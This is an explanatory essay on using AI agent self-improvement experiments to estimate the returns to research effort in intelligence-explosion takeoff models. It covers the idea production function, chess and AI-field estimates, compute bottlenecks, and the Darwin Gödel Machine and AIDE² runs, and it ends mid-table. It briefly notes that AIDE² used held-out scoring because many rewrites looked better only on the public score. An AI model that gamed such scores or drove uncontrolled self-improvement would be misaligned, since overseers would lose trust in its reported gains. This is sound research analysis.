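# Estimating returns to research effort from agent self-improvement experiments

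## Takeoff models and self-improving agents

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence would progress once AI systems do the research that improves them. Its predictions depend heavily on the returns to research effort, that is, on whether doubling the research put into AI software more than doubles the software's quality. If it does, automated research speeds up as it goes. Otherwise, progress slows down, though perhaps only after a period of rapid gains.

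Researchers have mostly estimated returns to research effort from historical records, for instance by comparing the number of published papers with measured gains in efficiency. Self-improvement runs now provide another kind of record. In these runs, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an agent, often its own, and the experimenters score the results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The runs look like small versions of the process in the takeoff models. The question is whether we can use their scores to predict if automated AI research would speed up or fade.

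### Software that improves software

AI progress comes from more and better hardware and from better software, and takeoff models use the word "software" broadly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses it for everything except the computing hardware: network architectures, training algorithms, ways of procuring data, prompts, and the code that surrounds a trained model.

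Many models hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, because software can improve much sooner. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which raises effective research labour (the amount of research done per unit of time, adjusted for quality). The added labour then produces further software improvements, which raise effective research labour again. But people and machines alike tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more research than the last.

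A toy example from Forethought shows how the two forces interact. One AI system writes one paper a month, and progress is measured in papers. The first two papers double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling takes less time than the first depends on how many papers it needs.

| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for the first three doublings | Outcome |
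|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Research has diminishing returns in every row of the table, but progress fades only if the difficulty of research grows faster than the workforce.

The size of the workforce on the first day of automation is a separate issue. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's computing power could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones. That workforce could make progress much faster in one step. The returns to research effort determine whether progress then keeps getting faster.

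### The idea production function

The usual mathematical form of the loop comes from the economics of innovation. Up to a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality, usually measured by how little computing power the software needs for a given performance, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress responds to more labour working at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by only about 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

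The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) E^λ

If β were zero, a research team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year, no matter how advanced it already was. If β were 1, the same team's yearly percentage improvement would halve each time A doubled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the function in this second form, with the number of researchers in place of E. It describes both exponents as rates at which research productivity declines, λ as the number of researchers grows and β as technology advances.

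While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because the researchers are themselves AI software. Chan and colleagues work through two cases. Suppose that all software progress makes AI systems cheaper to run. Then a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, and E doubles with it. Suppose instead that all progress makes training more efficient, so that a fixed stock of chips yields more capable systems and not more of them. E is then proportional to A only if the capability gains are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption that the paper itself calls potentially questionable. Granting it, both cases give E = kA for some constant k, and substitution gives

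(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of software quality is thus proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ > β and falls if λ < β. In takeoff models, the returns to research effort are the ratio r = λ/β, so growth accelerates when r > 1.

The same ratio also has a meaning before automation, so it might be measurable in advance. If research labour grows at a steady percentage per year, software can grow at a steady percentage only when A^(−β) E^λ stays constant, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. So r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. Forethought defines r by cumulative research effort instead, but the two definitions agree under steady exponential growth because cumulative effort and current effort double at the same rate. The toy example fits the equation with λ = 1, and the rows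 of its table correspond to an r of about 0.63, exactly 1, and about 1.71.

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. "Fading" in these models refers to this falling growth rate. The equation sets no ceiling on A, and the early doublings can still be quick. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so in all A improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

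At r = 1 the growth rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. It would be a coincidence if r were exactly 1, unless governments or companies steered progress towards that value by loosening and tightening constraints.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the durations add up to a finite total. If the growth rate at the moment of full automation is g, the equation reaches infinity after a time of 1/(g(λ−β)). This endpoint isn't meant literally because, as Chan and colleagues note, some problems have to be solved in sequence and physical hardware has limited speed. Growth still accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

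The ratio r determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as A grows, but the size of the change depends on the difference λ − β. For example, λ = 1.4 with β = 1 and λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 both give r = 1.4, but doubling A raises the growth rate by about 32 per cent in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second. An experiment that recovered only r could therefore show that progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

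The value of r also cannot be constant. A fixed amount of hardware can do only so much, and close to that limit no amount of research will produce another doubling, so r must eventually drop below 1 and approach zero. Nobody knows where the limit lies. Forethought argues that it is unlikely to be just above human level, partly because developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that there is still a lot of waste to remove. If that is right, r could stay above 1 for a long time after automation. Because r is not constant, a measured value applies only to the range of A in which it was measured.

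The equation also omits limits on data and on experiment compute (the computing power spent on testing ideas), which Chan and colleagues set aside "for simplicity". The step E = kA assumes that no research task still requires a human. The power-law form is also a choice, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas do not get harder to find.

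### How a self-improvement run works

The AI agents used in these experiments have two parts. One is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. The other part is the code around the model, called the scaffold (some papers call it a harness), which gives the model tools, memory and a way of working. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, controls how much of the earlier work is included in its input, runs the programs it writes and determines the next step.

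*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model's weights plus a scaffold, and sorts methods of self-improvement by which of the two they change. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. Editing the scaffold's code or text is faster and easier to undo. Many experiments therefore freeze the weights, so that only the scaffold changes during the run.

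A typical run of this kind starts with a simple agent, which the experimenters score on a benchmark. An AI agent then reads the simple agent's code, usually with logs of its failures, and rewrites it. The rewrite might add a step that summarizes a long history, or a rule for trying a different approach when progress stalls. The new version attempts the same benchmark, and its code and score go into an archive of all the versions so far. One version from the archive becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. The run continues until the budget or the planned number of rounds is used up.

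Runs differ in how they use the archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps a family tree that stores each variant's source code and evaluation results, and it can draw on several branches for one rewrite. The system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) always edits the best version found so far. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) samples from a wider archive, which keeps mediocre versions available in case their descendants turn out well. In *SelfSearch* (2026), scores do not guide the search at all, because the agents see no benchmark tasks or results while they rewrite themselves and the experimenters score them only afterwards.

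Experiments described as "self-improvement" differ in whether the researcher agent, which proposes changes, is also the target agent, which is changed and scored. This difference matters for any comparison with takeoff models. In *SelfSearch*, the same implementation does the benchmark tasks and rewrites itself, so a change to the target also changes the researcher. *CoEvoBench* (2026) separates the two so that it can compare language models as researchers by how much they improve a given target. The main run of Srikanth and colleagues also separates them. A human-engineered agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes the rewrites, while the target runs on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, which is why Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but the researcher agent does not change.

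A run with an unchanging researcher holds the quality of research labour fixed. If the amount of work per unit of time is also steady, E is constant, and the growth rate A^(−β) E^λ falls as A rises for any β above zero. This happens even when full automation would make growth accelerate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2, and under full automation each doubling would take about 71 per cent as long as the one before. A fixed researcher working on the same software would take about 41 per cent longer for each doubling than for the one before. Because the model predicts slowing gains in such a run whether r is above or below 1, they are not evidence that r is below 1.

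Full self-improvement, in which the same agent does the research and is improved by it, is closer to the loop in the takeoff models, but its scores are harder to interpret. Scores could rise steadily because improvements are not getting harder to find, or because the agent is becoming a better researcher fast enough to offset the added difficulty. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

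### Why experiments entered the debate

Builders of self-improving agents had already borrowed some of the economists' framing. Srikanth and colleagues begin with the finding that returns diminish as cumulative spending on research and development grows, and they present sustained self-improvement as a way to counter this. On the economists' side, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, called for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they argued that theory and statistical analysis of historical data had already yielded most of the evidence they could, and that experiments were the best next source.

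They argued partly that the data are poor. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision, while a count of staff and chips at the leading companies leaves out academic research. For output, there was often only an average growth rate, with no record of how software quality changed from year to year. They also doubted that the model would hold during an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research inputs many times over within a few years. Economists built the model for economies in which those inputs grow by a few per cent a year.

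More statistical analysis of the same records could not fix these problems, but an experimenter can vary one input while holding the others constant. Ho and Whitfill's suggestions included randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much software progress each made, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

They did not describe experiments with agents that rewrite their own code. Still, self-improvement runs have several features that the historical record lacks. The experimenters know which agent did the research, can log the resources it used, and can start again from the same point. Srikanth and colleagues also gave every version of their target agent the same budget for each task, covering both the model's tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and the cost of running its programs, so a higher score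 had to come from a better method rather than extra computation. Historical data do not allow this control because computing power and software improved together.

Ho and Whitfill expected cost to be an obstacle, since testing whether an innovation holds at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier training run. Rewriting a scaffold avoids that expense because it doesn't train the underlying model, but it is still expensive. Srikanth and colleagues finished their main run in eight days, but when they tested whether an improved agent was also a better researcher, they could afford only three repeats for each of the two agents they compared, too few to show which was better.

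## How returns to research effort have been estimated so far

Existing estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from historical records of research and progress. For most areas of AI software, the central estimates lie between 1 and 2, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. The best-documented case, a chess engine, gives about 0.83. The AI estimates come from years in which computing power grew quickly alongside the research workforce. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, a simple correction reduces each AI estimate to about a third of its value, which puts the central estimates below 1.

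### Dividing growth rates

The simplest method divides the growth rate of software quality, g_A, by the growth rate of research input, g_E. Under steady exponential growth, the idea production function makes this quotient equal to r:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The same division works outside software. In the United States, productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating r, works through this case and gets about 0.25 with a more careful statistical fit.

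The division can give a badly wrong estimate when growth isn't close to a steady exponential. If a team of constant size starts work on a new problem and makes progress, the division gives an infinite r whatever the true value is, because the team's size has a growth rate of zero. The division also overestimates r, though less severely, whenever a field still has easy improvements left and progresses faster than the growth of its workforce would sustain in the long run.

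Researchers also have to decide what to count. For a chess engine, the research input might be the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. Software quality is also hard to measure because it can't be observed directly. Researchers either fix a benchmark score and record how the resources needed to reach it fall over time, or fit a statistical model that averages over many systems. Both methods reduce quality to one number, though it has many dimensions. Some innovations save more computation on large problems than on small ones, and a narrow benchmark can become easier while a broad one barely changes.

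Even a perfect division yields only the ratio λ/β. To estimate the two exponents separately, a researcher needs periods in which research input and output moved differently, and these are rare. In the American data, input and output have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, because of this correlation, the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the research input they measured had no effect on productivity.

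### Computer chess

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has an unusually detailed record. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. They also know how much Elo the engine gains from faster hardware, so they can express an update as the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Erdil and colleagues counted about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. The record runs from 2013 to 2024 and contains 255 measurements of efficiency.

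They fitted a version of the idea production function with random variation, including occasional jumps to allow for Stockfish's abrupt improvement in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is quite compatible with the data. Even at the central estimate, if chess engines did their own research under this equation, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6 per cent longer than the one before.

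Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of the number of tests (23 per cent a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The division assumes a steady state, and the fitted exponents suggest that Stockfish was far from one. With an r of 0.83 and testing that grows by 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth should eventually settle at about 19 per cent a year, much slower than the growth observed. Much of Stockfish's progress came from the testing that was already under way, but the division attributes all of it to the growth in testing.

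The chess data contain evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the record and predicted the rest, including the test counts improved the predictions only slightly. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so progress may drive testing as well as the reverse. This could bias the estimate in either direction, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for it.

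Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives chess more weight than any other software field because chess has the best data. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against accelerating progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Another advantage of chess is that the Stockfish data measure how efficiently a finished program runs, which is the kind of efficiency that directly enlarges an automated workforce.

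### AI fields with sparser records

For most areas of software, researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years. That is too little data to fit an equation with three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started from a deliberately vague prior distribution, in which r had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on a single data point for each field. They measured research input by counting the different authors who had published papers in the field.

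| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Result of dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

(Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming optimizes a quantity under linear constraints.)

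Some of the doubling times are rough. The figure for SAT solvers combines the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years with a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to what simple division gives, but this agreement is little reassurance. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior that made steady exponential growth the typical outcome, and a single growth rate can't show whether a field was growing that way. A researcher who had only the two average growth rates from the Stockfish record, for example, couldn't tell that 2.4 was too high.

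Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They say they measured input by the number of published papers, but Chan and colleagues say it was the number of authors. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues list the 90 per cent intervals but do not say which field each belongs to. The interval from 1.07 to 3.21 must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill report that the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. The interval from 0.73 to 2.09 is very probably for computer vision and the one from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, which matches the order in which Ho and Whitfill list the fields and the pattern in the 2024 estimates.

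Taken at face value, these numbers suggest acceleration, especially for language models. But they rest on the assumption that software quality grew at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this quite weak, and point out that growth may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Counting computing power as a research input

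Paper counts leave out the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It treats research input as a combination of experiment compute and human labour, and needs four numbers. The growth rates among them are continuous annual rates, so 1.1 means a roughly threefold increase per year.

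- Software efficiency grew at 1.1.
- Spending on compute grew at 1.3.
- The number of staff grew at 0.85.
- The compute elasticity was 0.67, meaning that 1 per cent more compute adds 0.67 per cent to research input.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the elasticity of compute from spending. In a competitive market, a company should divide its research budget so that the last dollar spent on compute is as useful as the last dollar spent on staff. The elasticity of compute then equals compute's share of the budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget had 1 billion dollars for research compute and 700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. A more detailed calculation gave 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill averaged the two figures.

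If labour accounts for the remaining 0.33, research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. Changing the compute share hardly affects this result, as a share of 59 per cent gives 0.99 and a share of 75 per cent gives 0.93. The choice of input measure matters far more, since a count of papers gave a central estimate of 1.9 for the same field.

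This r describes what happens when compute and labour grow together. In a software-driven takeoff the stock of hardware is fixed and only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill work out the consequence for the Cobb-Douglas form, the standard economic formula in which each input keeps the same elasticity however much of it there is. With ε for the compute elasticity, K for experiment compute and L for labour, research input is

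K^ε L^(1−ε)

After full automation, L is proportional to A, while K stays fixed. Research input then grows only as A^(1−ε), and progress accelerates only if (1−ε)λ/β is above 1. With ε at about two thirds, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and the 0.96 from the OpenAI data becomes 0.32. Only the top of the language-model interval stays above 1, falling from 3.21 to 1.07.

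The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, though with declining efficiency, for instance through more careful choice of experiments. If the two are stronger complements than that, extra labour eventually achieves nothing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a more general formula, in which ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas corresponds to ρ = 0. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would raise the pace of software progress at most about thirtyfold. A compute bottleneck of this strength would therefore eventually stop the acceleration, but it would leave room for a very large speed-up first.

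Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from data whether compute and labour are complements or substitutes, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. According to Ho and Whitfill's summary, compute and labour are substitutes if experiments of any size are equally informative, but very strong complements if useful experiments must be close to the size of a frontier training run. In the second version, compute remains a bottleneck even as algorithms improve. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given experiment needs, but they make frontier training more efficient by the same proportion, so an experiment near the new frontier takes as much of the hardware as before.

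It is unsettled which version is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. But Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The answer can change r by a factor of three or more, so it matters at least as much as the statistical uncertainty in the estimates.

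### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to forecast how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged across the three AI fields, the central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

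A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. For the length of the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. They round up to nine doublings, and the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears, and it ignores limits on compute. It also starts from the current pace of progress, so it excludes any immediate jump in pace from adding a huge automated workforce.

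The table repeats the arithmetic with other exponents. Every row starts with a doubling of 4.5 months.

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 | 11 |
| Both exponents halved | 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 25 | 3.4 |
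| Lower λ, so that r = 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 75 | 0.29 |
| λ cut to a third because compute is fixed | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1.46 | about 280 | 0.03 |

At r = 0.8, close to the chess estimate, software quality would still double a little more than three times in the first 17 months, but its growth rate would have fallen by about a third by then. Nine doublings would take more than six years, or over two decades with the Cobb-Douglas correction.

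The row with halved exponents may be the biggest problem for the forecast, because it has the same r as the original but takes about 32 months to reach the tenfold pace, almost twice as long. The timetable depends on λ−β, and historical data of this kind can't separate λ from β with any confidence. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, since it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They hope the ratio is reasonably accurate even where the exponents are not, but an accurate ratio alone wouldn't support the figure of 17 months.

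The length of the first doubling is uncertain too. The software growth rate of 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill used corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.6 months, which would lengthen the 17 months to 29.

### Reasons the true value could be lower or higher

The most serious reason to expect a lower r is that past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. Some innovations bring large gains only at scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Historical estimates count such gains as returns to research, although the same research would have achieved less on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. The split between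 the two is often just an assumption. For example, the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates measure only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They undercount progress because they leave out later training and improvements to the scaffold. Self-improvement runs could help fill this gap, since many of them change the scaffold. Another omission is the value of ability. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one outstanding researcher, in which case more capable AI systems would add more to research labour than the equation E = kA allows.

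Spillovers between fields can bias the estimates either way, depending on whether the research left out grew faster or slower than the research counted. For the method based on OpenAI's budget, Ho and Whitfill expect the true r to be higher than the estimate. That method leaves out academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including academia would lower the growth rate of research input, so the same software progress would have taken fewer doublings of effort.

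The AI estimates also measure different quantities from the one the takeoff equation requires. The computer vision data track the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data track how many examples a system needs to learn a task. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a trained system. For language models, that cost has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, partly because of better hardware. Nobody has estimated whether the returns to research are similar for training and running systems, so the direction of the error is unknown.

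### What an experiment would have to do better

An experimenter could separate the effects of labour and compute by starting several groups of researcher agents from the same software, then giving some groups more labour and others more experiment compute. Assigning these increases at random would also avoid the problem in the chess data, where promising ideas may have attracted more testing.

Estimating r requires varying the research input. If every run uses the same steady amount of labour, the effect of λ can't be distinguished from the constant in the idea production function. The shape of the progress curve might still reveal β, the rate at which progress gets harder, but λ, and therefore the ratio r, would remain unknown.

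Output has to be measured in a unit for which doubling is meaningful. Stockfish has such a unit because its developers measured how much computing time is equivalent to an Elo point, but most agent benchmarks have no such conversion. Each run also needs repeated measurements. Even with perfect data, Erdil and colleagues need to know software quality at four or more points in time to determine the three unknowns in the equation, and random variation increases the number needed.

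The Stockfish estimate of r uses 255 measurements over eleven years, but it is still too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate cover about 0.53 to 1.13. A self-improvement experiment with a few dozen scored versions would need much less noise, or many repeated runs, to answer that question.

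## What three self-improvement experiments recorded

The teams that ran the three experiments below wanted to improve agents or compare language models, not to estimate r. But each experiment recorded an amount of research and a gain in performance, which is enough for a first, naive estimate.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI built AIDE², a system in which an unchanging agent rewrites a research agent. In *CoEvoBench*, researchers from Alibaba Group and two Chinese universities gave five language models a day each to improve a small AI agent by changing its scaffold, its weights or both.

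| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | CoEvoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher agent | The target agent itself, with a separate model that proposes the changes | A human-engineered agent | Five leading language models, each in its own runs |
| What it rewrites | The scaffold of a coding agent | The scaffold of a research agent | The scaffold and weights of an agent built on a small model |
| What stays fixed | All model weights and the rule for choosing which version to rewrite | All model weights, the researcher agent and the budget for each task | The researcher agent, the starting point, the time and the hardware |
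| What the experimenters score | Bug fixes and programming exercises | AI research and development tasks | Tasks in five areas, from bug fixes to customer service |
| Length of a run | 80 rewrites, about two weeks | 99 rewrites, eight days | At most 24 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs) |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. Their starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for displaying or overwriting whole files. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, whose weights stayed frozen.

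Each iteration began with a random draw from the archive of earlier versions, weighted towards those with high scores and few working offspring. A version that scored 50 per cent had about ten times the weight of one that scored 20 per cent, and a version's weight halved after its first working offspring. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, then read the selected version's code, the log of a task that version had failed, and the hidden tests for that task, and wrote a request for one general improvement. The selected version carried out the request on its own code. In the main run, only 51 per cent of the rewritten agents could still edit code, and the rest never entered the archive.

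The agent therefore improved itself only in part. It wrote the new code, but o1, which never changed, decided what to build.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a real bug report or similar request and must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Running 60 problems cost about 350 dollars, so Zhang and colleagues tested new versions of the agent in stages. Every new version attempted 10 problems, and versions that could still edit code attempted 50 more. A version attempted another 140 only if it solved over 40 per cent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. The first 60 problems all came from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

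After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50 per cent of the problems, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent. It could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a language model choose among them. Two of its ancestors scored lower than the versions they came from. The result was 39.7 per cent when Zhang and colleagues always rewrote the highest-scoring version, and 23 per cent when they kept only the latest working version.

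They also tried the method on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did the rewriting, but the agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini during scoring. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 exercises used to compare versions, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Luck probably explains part of the gap between the two final scores, because the top scorer among dozens of versions is likely to be one that did unusually well on those 50 exercises by chance. The 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified may be too high for the same reason. Even without this selection effect, a score of 50 per cent on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The method seems fairly reliable, since three separate runs on the Polyglot subset averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

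Zhang and colleagues put other language models into the finished scaffolds to see whether the gains depended on one model. The results varied a lot.

| Scaffold from the run on | Language model | Benchmark | Starting agent | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 33.0% |
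| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot a scaffold that had more than doubled o3-mini's score added only about one point to either Claude model's score. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The best scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, nearly as much as the run on Polyglot itself, but the best scaffold from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

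The main run cost about $22,000. The stronger versions cost more to operate than the starting agent, and the experimenters did not hold this cost constant, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation, such as repeated attempts at each problem.

These are early results, and their main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is now considered much less reliable. By February 2026, the best score on it had reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that month, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that language models have been trained on its problems or their solutions. OpenAI also audited the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark,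 had tests that reject correct solutions.

Contamination alone can't explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because both scores come from the same frozen model. A better scaffold might still help a model use solutions it has memorized.

### AIDE²

The target agent in AIDE² itself does a narrow kind of research. It receives a program and a measure of its performance, then edits the program until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. Its tasks came from three areas: training machine-learning models, solving combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. This work is closer than bug fixing to the research in takeoff models.

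Srikanth and colleagues gave each task two scores. The target agent saw a public score while it worked. When it finished, it submitted one solution, which the experimenters scored on data the agent had never seen. The agent's grade was the average of these private scores, and a rewrite replaced the best version so far only if it got a higher grade. This precaution mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public score.

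The main run produced 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven were accepted as the new best version, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that proposed the rewrites, which engineers at Weco had developed over two years, had a grade of 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs of the same procedure produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

Each accepted improvement raised the grade by about 0.011 on average, only slightly above the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between versions that Srikanth and colleagues treat as normal run-to-run variation. A lucky grade can therefore put a version in first place, and later rewrites then build on it. Tests on tasks that were not used to select versions are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues ran four such tests on the starting agent, the best versions after 47 and 85 steps, and the human-engineered agent.

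| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (performance in programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
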